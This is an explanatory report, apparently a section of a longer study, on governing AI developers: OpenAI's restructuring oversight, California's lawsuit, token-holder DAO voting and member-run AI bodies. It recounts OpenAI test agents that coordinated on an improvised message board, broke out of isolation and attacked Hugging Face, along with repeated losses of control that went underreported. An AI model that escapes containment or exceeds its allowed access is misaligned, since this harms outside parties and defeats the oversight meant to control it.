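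The remaining terms mostly give the state information. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move out of California. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine those transactions, but the agreement provides no money for experts to examine a dangerous model.

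Notice of a transaction does not give Bonta the power to veto it. If he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to change it or ask a court to stop it. Any dispute over the agreement goes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

### What the safety committee has done

Musk's failed lawsuit produced the best public evidence about the committee. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review, and that he had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript.

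The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. It does not show which models the committee delayed, how long the delays lasted or what risks prompted them. A company can tolerate a week's delay that does little harm to its business, so the lack of pushback may mean either that management respects the committee or that the committee has never asked for anything that would seriously harm the business. The agreements did not require Kolter to disclose even this much to the public. He explained the committee's work in open court only because a private plaintiff sued, on a claim that the jury later rejected as filed too late.

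OpenAI's record on its own safety rules is mixed. Its Preparedness Framework sets out when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that OpenAI paused some training and evaluation when its Astra model approached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. But OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and had last updated it in April 2025. The framework did not describe the committee's power to stop a release, or the safeguards that a model at the critical level would need. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

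### Two boards with mostly the same directors

The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but in late 2026 nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sat on the company's board. To dismiss most of the company's directors, they would have to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues. The agreement addresses these divided loyalties through annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

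The agreements also required OpenAI to find, within a year, a second Foundation director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, would join its board but not the company's.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year after the restructuring, says OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. The review is stored in the same web account as documents from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 non-profit, labour and philanthropic organisations, which appears to have written it. It calls Christiano's appointment last-minute, which seems harsh because OpenAI had about seven weeks left. Its point that two independent directors cannot outvote nine is harder to dispute.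 The two can still ask awkward questions and put objections on record, and Christiano is better qualified than most people to do so.

Several directors also have business interests that overlap with OpenAI's. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement with California, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The report card calls these dealings a pattern of self-dealing. A director's stake in a supplier does not prove that the contract was bad, but it is a conflict of interest of the kind the duty of loyalty is meant to control. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent and lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

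### $167 billion and few staff

At the end of 2025 the Foundation had about $167 billion in assets, which made it the largest charity in the United States. That year it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or about one dollar for every $4,000 in assets. The asset and grant totals come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes.

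The comparison makes the Foundation look worse than it should, because the Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and gained its very large stake with two months of the year left. Nearly all its wealth is in shares of a private company and rights to more of them, which it cannot spend like cash.

What the Foundation does next is a fairer test. In March 2026 it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.6% of those assets. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion, but the rule does not apply to it. Not For Private Gain called the slow pace surprising because OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon. A charity that thinks the next few years will be decisive has a weak case for saving its money, but the Foundation had no full-time staff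 until March and could easily waste billions by hurrying.

The lack of staff matters more for oversight than for grants. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time for the Foundation on supervising the company. The Foundation had no chief executive, and the committee's members were part-time directors. At Musk's trial, Taylor said the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the non-profit as a grantmaking organisation. OpenAI's position is defensible on practical grounds, because the company employs the people who know how the models work. But if the Foundation leaves safety to the company, its committee has to judge the company's work using mostly information from the company.

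Under the agreement with California, the company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore insist on its own team of safety engineers now. The main obstacle would be getting its directors to agree, as most of them also run the company that would pay for the team.

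The company could have answered many of these questions in its first annual report, but it had not published one when Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026. It still had until late October to do so, and it is unclear whether a report has appeared since.

### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills. Before the attack, people at OpenAI had made several decisions that looked like safety decisions, which the Foundation's committee was supposed to oversee.

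Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures. Agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May, the day Kolter testified. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

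Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. If it did, it apparently allowed the tests to continue. If it did not, the agreements may be partly at fault. Kolter is entitled to the safety information that the company's board receives, so a warning that never reaches the board might not reach him either. The committee's clearest power, halting a release, was also of little use because these models did harm before OpenAI had released them. Its general authority also covers development, but it cannot act on problems it has not heard about.

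OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. The committee has the formal authority to do this, but that authority also means the failure it examines may be partly its own. OpenAI's other responses do not depend on the committee. The company promised better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, and said the incident had not affected its customers' data. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They have technical skills that part-time directors and state lawyers mostly lack, but they are there at OpenAI's invitation and cannot dismiss anyone.

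### California goes to court

Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. On 16 November it sued both the Foundation and the company in the San Francisco Superior Court. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses both of misleading and endangering the public. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money and any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

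The lawsuit is strong evidence that a public official will act against OpenAI, but weaker evidence for charity supervision. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. He could use either law against a company that no charity controls. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he told an audience in September that his team was looking very closely at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He may have chosen these laws for tactical reasons, since it is probably easier to show that a company misled its customers than that a charity's directors breached their duty to humanity. Bonta reserved all his rights in the 2025 agreement, so charity claims could still follow.

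The complaint also suggests that the state did not learn what it needed to know from the regular meetings under the agreement. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all of them and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. A court has yet to test these allegations. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that it has improved safety since the summer. The agreement was supposed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations", but within 13 months he was suing to get answers. The agreement requires 21 days' notice of four events, and loss of control over a model is not one of them.

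The penalties alone are unlikely to deter OpenAI. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. The sum might be far larger if the court counted misled customers instead. The Foundation would also have to pay any penalty from assets meant for the public, so the state would be fining the charity it is supposed to protect. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models could do more good, but a judge would need technical help to write it, and somebody would have to check that OpenAI obeyed.

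The attorneys general had the most influence in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it. OpenAI gave up its first plan and accepted 20 conditions in return for their agreement not to object. A year later it needed nothing comparable from Bonta, and he had to go to court. OpenAI's planned flotation may give him influence again. If it required changes that materially weakened the Class N shares, the Foundation would have to notify him before consenting, and investors would not want to buy shares in a company whose main regulator was asking a judge to block the flotation. If the flotation did not affect those shares, he might have no special say in it. EyesOnOpenAI has already asked another regulator, the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, to pause the flotation or attach conditions until OpenAI explains the risks of its structure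 to investors.

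## The case for voting by token holders

Trustees and attorneys general act for people who have no vote. Supporters of token networks think those people should be able to buy tokens and vote directly. They see little reason to trust five trustees or two state officials with a technology that a few companies already dominate.

### Owners instead of guardians

SingularityNET (2019), an online marketplace for AI services that also funds research on AGI, said in its second white paper that AI's benefits should not go only to "a small set of powerful institutions". It hoped to become a democratically governed "decentralized self-organizing cooperative", a phrase that its spin-off NuNet repeats. Its founder, Ben Goertzel, argued in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) that decentralised infrastructure lowers the odds that any one party gains autocratic power over AGI, and gave the internet and the Linux operating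 system as models. Linux is a slightly awkward model for token voting, because wealth doesn't bring extra votes there and its creator, Linus Torvalds, still has the final say over its core.

Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, puts more weight on ownership. In university talks in 2026, he said he wanted to give people without hope in an AI future "a sense of hope and participation", according to macrozack's *5 Lessons from Const on Campus*. Bittensor's validators grade the AI work that the network pays for, and Steeves sees token holders as the people who grade the validators. He accepts that token holders follow money and social media, but thinks a project's popularity is partly a sign of whether its team can deliver.

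In *AI DAOs* (2016), the AI researcher Trent McConaghy described decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) run by AI, which could own things, grow rich and perhaps escape human control. He suggested that token holders could hand their votes to software, starting with a program that said yes to everything. His argument concerns what AI could do with a DAO and hardly supports letting people vote in one. McConaghy went on to found the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol, which is a more useful example because it later let its token holders award grants.

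The simplest argument for token voting is that holders lose money from bad decisions about the network, so they have a reason to pay attention that Anthropic's trustees lack. Davidson (2024), an economist at RMIT University, describes token governance as an attempt to reduce agency costs, the losses that owners suffer when the people they rely on serve themselves.

Anyone who keeps their tokens shares the loss from a bad decision, so Forkast's *Why DAOs need a more accountable governance model* is only half right to object that a malicious vote costs the voter nothing directly. But most people's share is small. Someone with $1,000 of tokens loses $100 if a bad decision cuts the price by a tenth, and their vote would almost never have changed the result, so they have little reason to spend an evening reading a long technical proposal. A large holder has more reason to read it, but could also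 vote for something harmful and sell before anyone else notices.

Supporters also value the public record. Outsiders learned of the delays at OpenAI only from court testimony, whereas anyone can watch a vote on a blockchain and see the voting weight behind each choice. But the record does not give voters' names or reasons, and it can help a briber, who can check how someone voted before paying them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that some DAOs have begun to offer private voting, partly because of concerns about bribery and coercion.

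Thousands of token holders are also difficult to pressure. Paris Blockchain Week introduced Steeves as the co-founder of a network that keeps AI open and "hard to coerce". A government or a big investor can pressure five publicly known trustees, but it would struggle even to find most of a network's token holders. This resistance to pressure would be a disadvantage if a model had to be switched off, and *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) warns that an AI DAO would be difficult to shut down. A rich opponent also doesn't have to persuade the holders if it can buy their tokens.

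### How a vote works

In a DAO whose programs carry out its decisions, a vote usually follows these steps:

1. Someone with enough tokens, or enough backers, posts a proposal. It contains the exact instructions that the program will run, such as a payment of 10,000 tokens to a particular account.
2. The program takes a snapshot of everyone's holdings at a fixed moment. Tokens that people buy later carry no votes on this proposal, so nobody can vote, pass the same tokens to a friend and have them counted again.
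3. Holders vote themselves or through a delegate, whom they must usually have chosen before the snapshot.
4. When voting closes, the program checks whether turnout reached the quorum, the minimum for a valid result.
5. It adds up the votes by weight and compares the share in favour with the passing threshold.
6. A successful proposal waits for a fixed period, often several days, so that people can look for mistakes or sell their tokens.
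7. The program carries out the instructions without needing an official's agreement.

Suppose that Y, N and A are the numbers of tokens voting yes, voting no and abstaining, and that S is the number entitled to vote. With a passing threshold t and a quorum q, a proposal passes if both of these are true:

Y ÷ (Y + N) ≥ t

(Y + N + A) ÷ S ≥ q

In a network with 100 million tokens, a proposal might need a yes share of 65% and a quorum of 10%. If 8 million tokens vote yes, 3 million vote no and half a million abstain, the yes share is 73% and turnout is 11.5%, so the proposal passes with the support of 8% of all tokens. If its opponents had not voted, turnout would have been 8.5% and the proposal would have failed. Some DAOs remove this perverse incentive not to vote by leaving "no" votes out of the turnout figure.

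Voting thresholds can also change as a network matures. SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, written largely by members of a council elected by token holders, describes the schedule in the 2019 white paper. In the first two years, token holders would decide minor changes by a 51% majority. Major changes would need 51% in the third and fourth years and 65% from the fifth year.

Real votes are often less automatic than the seven steps suggest. Ocean Protocol's *Introducing OceanDAO* set out the rules for its first round of grants, in December 2020. Applicants needed at least 5,000 OCEAN, the project's token, which staff checked. Voters got one vote for each OCEAN in their own wallets before voting opened, but tokens left on an exchange did not count. Each wallet could back only one proposal. After six days of voting, the five most popular proposals would receive 10,000 OCEAN each,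 provided they had more than 1% of the vote. The announced rules included no quorum.

The foundation behind Ocean Protocol funded the grants, promised not to vote and reserved the right to change the rules. By the third round, 20 projects were competing, and the organisers raised the number of grants from 9 to 12, according to the ballot on Goverland, a site that tracks DAO votes. The increase was probably popular, but token holders had not voted for it.

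### Votes that carry themselves out, and votes that don't

In a self-executing vote, the program that counts the votes also controls the money or the code. Allen and colleagues give the blockchains Tezos and Polkadot as examples. Votes on Bitcoin and Ethereum, at the other extreme, may help people coordinate but do not change the software. Many DAOs combine the two approaches. They poll their members on Snapshot, a website that charges no transaction fees, and then use a separate program or a group of key holders to act on the result. Some also have a security council that can overturn a vote it suspects is fraudulent.

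A poll can still bind people politically, as a non-binding referendum can bind a government, but someone remains free to ignore a result they dislike. In October 2025 NEAR, a blockchain that presents itself as a platform for AI, halved the rate at which it creates new tokens even though the community vote had missed its required threshold. The newsletter Own Your Mind reported this in *Who actually governs the platform layer* (2026), a comparison of four networks. The newsletter holds NEAR tokens, so it had little reason to make the project look bad.

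It also matters who decides what is put to a vote. When the council wrote its blueprint in 2024, only the foundation behind SingularityNET could start a vote, and it also chose the snapshot date and which wallets qualified. Holders could reject a proposal but not put forward an alternative. This falls well short of what the founding papers seem to promise, although their actual plans were more cautious than their language suggests. According to Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, under the original white paper only votes from people with a good enough reputation on the network counted, and every change they approved also needed the foundation's consent.

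Carrying out votes automatically removes that veto and a chance to catch mistakes. If holders approve a payment to the wrong account, the program will make it. The waiting period and the security council are meant to restore some human judgement without bringing back a board, though a council that can cancel any vote is not very different from a board.

### Changing how much each token counts

Most holders do not have time to study every proposal. Weiss, in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (2026), reported that Ali Yahya, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in June 2026 that crypto had spent ten years "rediscovering the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea". The usual solution is to let holders delegate their votes to someone else. If 50 people with 100 tokens each delegate to someone who also has 100, the delegate casts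 5,100 votes. The 50 people keep their tokens and can normally withdraw their votes before the next snapshot.

A delegate can specialise, publish reasons and lose support, which makes delegation the part of token voting closest to ordinary accountability. It can also give a few well-known people the power of a board. Aragon's *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI* revives McConaghy's idea of delegating to software instead, because "Token holders are busy folks". An AI delegate might oppose every proposal to create new tokens. Delegating to software would raise turnout, but a holder who does so and then forgets about it is no more attentive than one who never voted.

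Other systems give more votes to holders who lock up their tokens for longer. Han (2025) describes one such model, vote-escrow, in *A Review of DAO Governance*. In a common version, holders receive votes in proportion to the time left on the lock. If the maximum is four years, 100 tokens locked for the full period give 100 votes, while 100 locked for one year give 25. The votes shrink as the lock runs down unless the holder extends it. Someone who can't sell for four years has a reason to care about more than the token's short-term price, and *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* finds that lock-ups can reduce the risk of large holders exploiting small ones.

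Conviction voting gives tokens more weight the longer they stay behind a proposal. With a half-life of one week, 100 tokens count as 50 votes after one week, 75 after two and 87.5 after three. A speculator who arrives on the last day therefore has almost no influence. The same is true of anyone else who changes their mind late, so the method is poorly suited to an emergency such as a dangerous fault in a model.

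Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of wealth by making a wallet's votes equal the square root of its tokens, so 100 tokens give 10 votes and 10,000 tokens give 100. But a holder who splits 100 tokens across 100 wallets also gets 100 votes, and anyone can create wallets for free without giving a name. The table shows what happens when a large holder splits tokens this way and a small one doesn't.

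| Rule | Small holder (100 tokens) | Large holder (10,000 tokens) | Large holder's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 100 votes | 10,000 votes | 100 times |
| Vote-escrow: small holder locks for four years, large holder for one | 100 votes | 2,500 votes | 25 times |
| Quadratic, one wallet each | 10 votes | 100 votes | 10 times |
| Quadratic, large holder uses 10,000 wallets | 10 votes | 10,000 votes | 1,000 times |

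Without identity checks, quadratic voting can therefore be less equal than the system it replaces. The checks have to show that each voter is a different person, ideally without revealing who they are. Allen and colleagues consider the existing methods imperfect. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded World, an identity system built for this purpose, so people who bought tokens to get away from companies like OpenAI may not find it reassuring.

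### Selling up or copying the code

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain or vote, which he called voice. Citizens have voice but may find it hard to emigrate, while a supermarket's customers can leave but have little say in how the shop is run.

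Token holders can vote against a proposal and, if they lose, sell their tokens during the waiting period. If the code is open, they can also "fork" it, copying it to start a rival network under different rules. Ocean Protocol preferred forking to voting on most questions. It said it had no plans for a DAO to govern its software, and told people who wanted different software to suggest a change or make their own version. Supporters regard this ability to leave as a protection that no charity offers. Someone who dislikes what the OpenAI Foundation does with assets held for humanity cannot take a share of them elsewhere.

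Leaving an organisation can push it to respond to criticism. Covenant AI, a developer on Bittensor, left in April 2026 and accused the network of being too centralised. The price of Bittensor's token fell by about 18–20%, according to Value the Markets' *Understanding Bittensor's Path to Full Decentralization*. Steeves then offered a plan for decentralisation that included conviction voting for some holders. The departure had led to at least a promise of more say, but everyone who stayed had lost money through the fall in price.

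Selling tokens gives dissenting holders limited protection. The seller needs a buyer, who will pay less if the bad news is already public and who takes over the votes. The DAO, a 2016 investment fund, protected dissenters better by letting them "split" and take their share of the money with them. Most token holders have no such right. Forking also gives incomplete protection, because anyone can copy the code for free but the original network keeps its treasury, its name and most of its users. If the network develops AI, it may also keep the computing power, and the right to train a rival model is of little use without that.

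Hirschman also saw that easy exit can damage voice, since the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Locking up tokens helps to keep these people, but it removes the exit that was supposed to protect them. Exit also works badly against public harms. Parents who move a child out of a failing state school still live in a society that the school helps to educate. Similarly, a token holder who sells in protest at a dangerous model is still exposed to the harm it could do.

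Forking can even defeat a vote for caution. If token holders voted to withdraw an open model because it was too good at designing viruses, the losing side could keep its copy and continue working on it.

### What holders have decided so far

Token holders in AI projects have mostly voted about money and organisation. Voters in OceanDAO and in SingularityNET's Deep Funding programme, which pays for AI tools and community work, decided on grants. NEAR's vote was about emissions, the new tokens that a network creates and hands out. SingularityNET's holders also elected the council that wrote the blueprint. At their first meeting, the council's members realised they did not know why people had voted for them.

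The biggest decision was probably made in April 2024, when holders approved the plan to merge SingularityNET's token with those of Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explained that foundations of this kind usually need a majority vote for proposals that affect the fundamentals of their networks. The council publicly disagreed with SingularityNET's foundation, which had negotiated the merger in private and then asked holders to approve or reject it. In Bovens's terms, the holders were a forum with the power to impose a consequence, but they had to judge the deal without one of its main documents, the constitution of the combined organisation, which was still unpublished.

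Token holders have rarely voted on the AI models themselves. Allen and colleagues found that Modulus Labs and Giza, which were exploring DAOs for networks that run AI models, confined governance to technical settings. There seems to be no public record of token holders deciding which safety tests a major model must pass, or whether its developer may release it. The closest exception is Botto, an AI artist that a DAO manages and that, Weiss reports, has made millions from its art. Members vote on its pictures and so influence what it makes next, but this requires very different judgements from deciding whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

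*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), a paper from Sentient, a company that develops open models, goes further. It proposes that a community should own a model and shape its values, with each member's influence depending on their stake. The paper's first example is a model called Dobby, whose answers favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency even when users argue against them. But Sentient gathered the training data through a small campaign that used no blockchain programs. Dobby therefore shows that a developer can train a model on a group's opinions, but it doesn't show that token holders can control the developer.

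The main obstacle is enforcement. A program can pay a grant because the tokens are on the blockchain, but it cannot check what happens in the data centre where a model is trained. Holders might vote to remove dangerous biology papers from the training data and have no way of knowing whether anyone did. Allen and colleagues discuss a possible solution, in which developers would deposit tokens and lose them unless they proved that they had trained the model as instructed. The methods for producing such proofs are still far from able to handle the largest models. Until they can, holders must rely on whoever runs the computers to carry out a vote on training.

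Token holders could reasonably debate what a model should refuse to do, or how much risk is acceptable before release, although they would need experts to explain the test results. Some other decisions would not suit a public vote. Few token holders have useful opinions about the number of layers in a neural network, for example.

### The price and everyone else

A token holder's interest in the price can conflict with a stranger's interest in safety. Suppose a release would raise the value of a network's tokens by $100 million and cause $300 million of fraud against people who own none. Holders who cared only about the price would vote for it. Anthropic created its trust to deal with the same problem, but token voting has no equivalent of the trustees.

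The council that wrote SingularityNET's blueprint made this objection even though it owed its position to token holders. It argued that neither open code nor a blockchain was a substitute for including the people whom AGI will affect, "that is, all of humanity". It also complained that the organisation was spending more and more on development and almost nothing on ethics and safety.

Advocates can reply that anyone may become a token holder. Steeves hopes that ordinary people will own part of AI's future, rather than a few laboratories owning all of it. But votes cost money, and the people with the most to fear from a model may have the least to spend on tokens. In a network worth $2 billion, $50 buys a one forty-millionth share.

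A better reply is that harm eventually lowers the token's price. Users leave a network they don't trust, regulators restrict it, and exchanges may stop trading its token. A holder who expects to stay for years should want to avoid these outcomes, which is another argument for lock-ups. But the price reflects only the harms that somebody can make the network pay for. If the victims can't identify the people responsible, or can't sue them, the holders may never bear the cost.

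Goertzel's argument depends less on the voters' motives. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) presents SingularityNET as based on the hypothesis that democratic, decentralised foundations make an advanced ethical AI more likely. This might be true, but it concerns how future systems will develop, so the votes held so far on grants and mergers can't test it.

SingularityNET's original design did more than most to address the objection. As Built on Cardano describes it, the network would set aside a share of its tokens for work of social value, such as research into curing diseases, and give voters a monthly allowance of "benefit votes" to choose the tasks. The ballot would separate the question of what helps society from the question of what raises the price, but the voters would still be token holders. The council's blueprint instead proposed creating something like a citizens'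 assembly to help set SingularityNET's strategy, and replacing votes by token holders with votes by several groups with a stake in the outcome.

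## The case for governance by members and affected people

SingularityNET's council wanted something like a citizens' assembly because most people whom AGI will affect will never own a SingularityNET token. Those people also do not choose Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's directors. Supporters of participatory governance think that anyone who uses a model, or lives with its effects, should have a say in how its developer behaves, without having to buy a stake.

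### Who counts as affected

*Developments in the Law*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, makes the broadest argument, that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its impact. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review starts with the communities that experience AI's harms directly, and recommends cooperatives and similar structures. These communities are much easier to organise than the whole world's population. Delivery drivers who work under the same algorithm, for example, can find each other and agree on demands.

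Metagov, a research community that studies how groups govern themselves online, defines collective governance as a practice that "makes structures of power accountable to those affected by them". Its report, which The Living Library's *Collective Governance for AI* summarises, divides AI into layers and looks for ways to govern each collectively. The methods include electing board members, proposing policies, improving code, organising a union and holding a potluck. This is a much looser idea of accountability than Bovens's, because some of these methods impose no consequences on anyone. A potluck may build the trust that a union needs, but it can't penalise an employer who ignores workers, as a union can by striking.

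Many supporters of collective governance draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She found that users could often look after a shared resource for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. The systems that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that most users could help to change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small.

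Some parts of AI resemble the shared resources Ostrom studied. Volunteers' time and donated computing power can run out, and a shared dataset decays if nobody maintains it. A finished open model is different because one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Its main danger is harm to outsiders, which is harder to control because the people governing the model may not know who is using it, whereas Ostrom's villagers knew who was fishing.

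Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister from 2022 to 2024, has used software to consult large groups of people. One program Tang promoted, Polis, lets people write short statements and vote on each other's. Nobody can reply, which leaves little room for quarrels. The program groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that appeal to several groups. In March 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers about a discussion of online fraud, and about 450 people took part in an online assembly. That July, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers. In Taiwan an elected parliament could act on the participants' ideas, but an AI developer that runs such an exercise also decides what to do with the results.

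### Four organisations without ordinary owners

Four bodies that produce open AI models, data or software show how much control members and volunteers have in practice.

| | Who votes? | Who pays? | Who can remove the leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LAION** | Its members, unless its statutes give a decision to the board | Donors and public research funders | The members, by default |
| **EleutherAI** | Three directors | Mostly a few large donors | The directors |
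| **Ai2** | Its directors | Mainly a foundation that Paul Allen's instructions created | The directors, for the chief executive |
| **PyTorch Foundation** | Representatives of member organisations | Corporate members | The governing board, with a four-fifths vote for the lead maintainer |

LAION (the Large-scale AI Open Network) has the legal form closest to a members' club. Its *GEP Policy* (2026) describes it as a non-profit association registered in Germany. Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher in Hamburg, built its huge dataset of links to captioned pictures with a small team of volunteers. According to *LAION Roars*, the dataset cost roughly $10,000. The Star's *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database* (2023) reported that Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had used it.

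German law normally requires seven members to register an association. The members elect the board unless the statutes provide otherwise, and a tenth of them can usually demand a meeting. VDC's *Satzung* (2025), the statutes of another German association, gives the members' meeting the usual powers to appoint and dismiss the board and approve the budget. A board under these rules is easier to remove than Anthropic's trustees, but only for people the association has admitted as members. If the voting members are mostly the founders, the board answers largely to itself. LAION's founders are still prominent. LAION's *The network* lists two of the three people who formally adopted its gender equality plan in March 2026, Schuhmann and Jenia Jitsev, as founders who still lead the organisation.

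Membership also did little for the people pictured in LAION's datasets. In December 2023, David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, reported that LAION's largest dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The children in those images were never members of LAION, and they depended on an outside researcher to find the problem.

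EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on Discord, a chat platform, who wanted to reproduce the large language models that companies kept closed. The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* describes the group as having no formal membership or constitution, only norms and a shared purpose. It was easy to join, and to leave if you wanted something different. Before EleutherAI became a non-profit in 2023, three groups left to found Conjecture, CarperAI and MedARC, according to The NonProfit Times.

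When EleutherAI became a charity, it gained a board that its volunteers do not elect. Siviq reproduces EleutherAI's 2024 tax filing, which lists three voting directors. They are Stella Biderman, the executive director, Colin Raffel, a computer scientist, and Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, one of EleutherAI's early sponsors. According to the filing, EleutherAI has no members, nobody outside the board can elect directors or approve their decisions, and its governing documents are not public. The volunteers therefore cannot dismiss Biderman, though the other two directors presumably could.

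Nearly all of EleutherAI's $2.8 million of revenue in 2024 came from gifts, and figures in its filing suggest that a few donors gave most of the money. To test whether a charity has broad support, American tax rules count a large private donor's gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total support. For EleutherAI in 2023 and 2024, that limit was about $95,000 per donor. Its gifts within the limit came to about $595,000, so at most six donors could have exceeded it, and those donors supplied at least 87% of EleutherAI's support.

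EleutherAI has turned down a very large sum, even though a charity with so few donors might be expected to do what they ask. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that a prominent venture capitalist promised Biderman $100 million, more than 30 times EleutherAI's annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status, and that she declined. Members might have made the same choice, but EleutherAI had none, so the outcome depended on its leaders' principles.

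Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014, but tax data in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* suggest that he did not leave it a large endowment. Ai2 spent $145 million in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $81 million, enough for less than seven months at that rate of spending. Gifts made up 99% of its revenue.

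Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to set up. His sister, Jody Allen, chairs the fund and sits on Ai2's board, according to Ai2's *Meet the board*. In March 2026, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cited unnamed people familiar with the situation, who said the fund would stop giving Ai2 an overall annual sum and consider individual proposals instead. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund's spokesperson said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

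Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, had already announced his departure, and Microsoft hired him along with three colleagues. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." That may well be true whoever governs the non-profit, but a funder could change what Ai2 worked on without dismissing any directors. People had downloaded Ai2's models and other releases more than 33 million times, but this gave them no vote in how Ai2 was run.

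Ai2 has other supporters. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia are backing a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science. In November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*). These grants make Ai2 less dependent on one foundation, though Nvidia and Google are large AI companies.

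### Companies as members

PyTorch is free software for building and training neural networks. Meta developed it and in 2022 moved it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. According to Meta AI, the new foundation's founding board also included AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia.

*The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2025) limits membership to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, so a programmer who uses PyTorch every day can contribute code but can't become a member. Each top-tier member appoints one person to the governing board. Ordinary corporate members get one seat for every ten of them, up to three seats, and the board chooses their representatives from the nominees. The board may give non-profit members a single seat or none.

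Meta gave up control gradually. In the first year it had 1.2 times as many votes as the other members' representatives combined, or about 55% of the total. From September 2024 it had 0.8 times as many, or about 44%. The charter gives no formula for the year in between, which looks like a drafting error. Since September 2025 each representative has had one vote.

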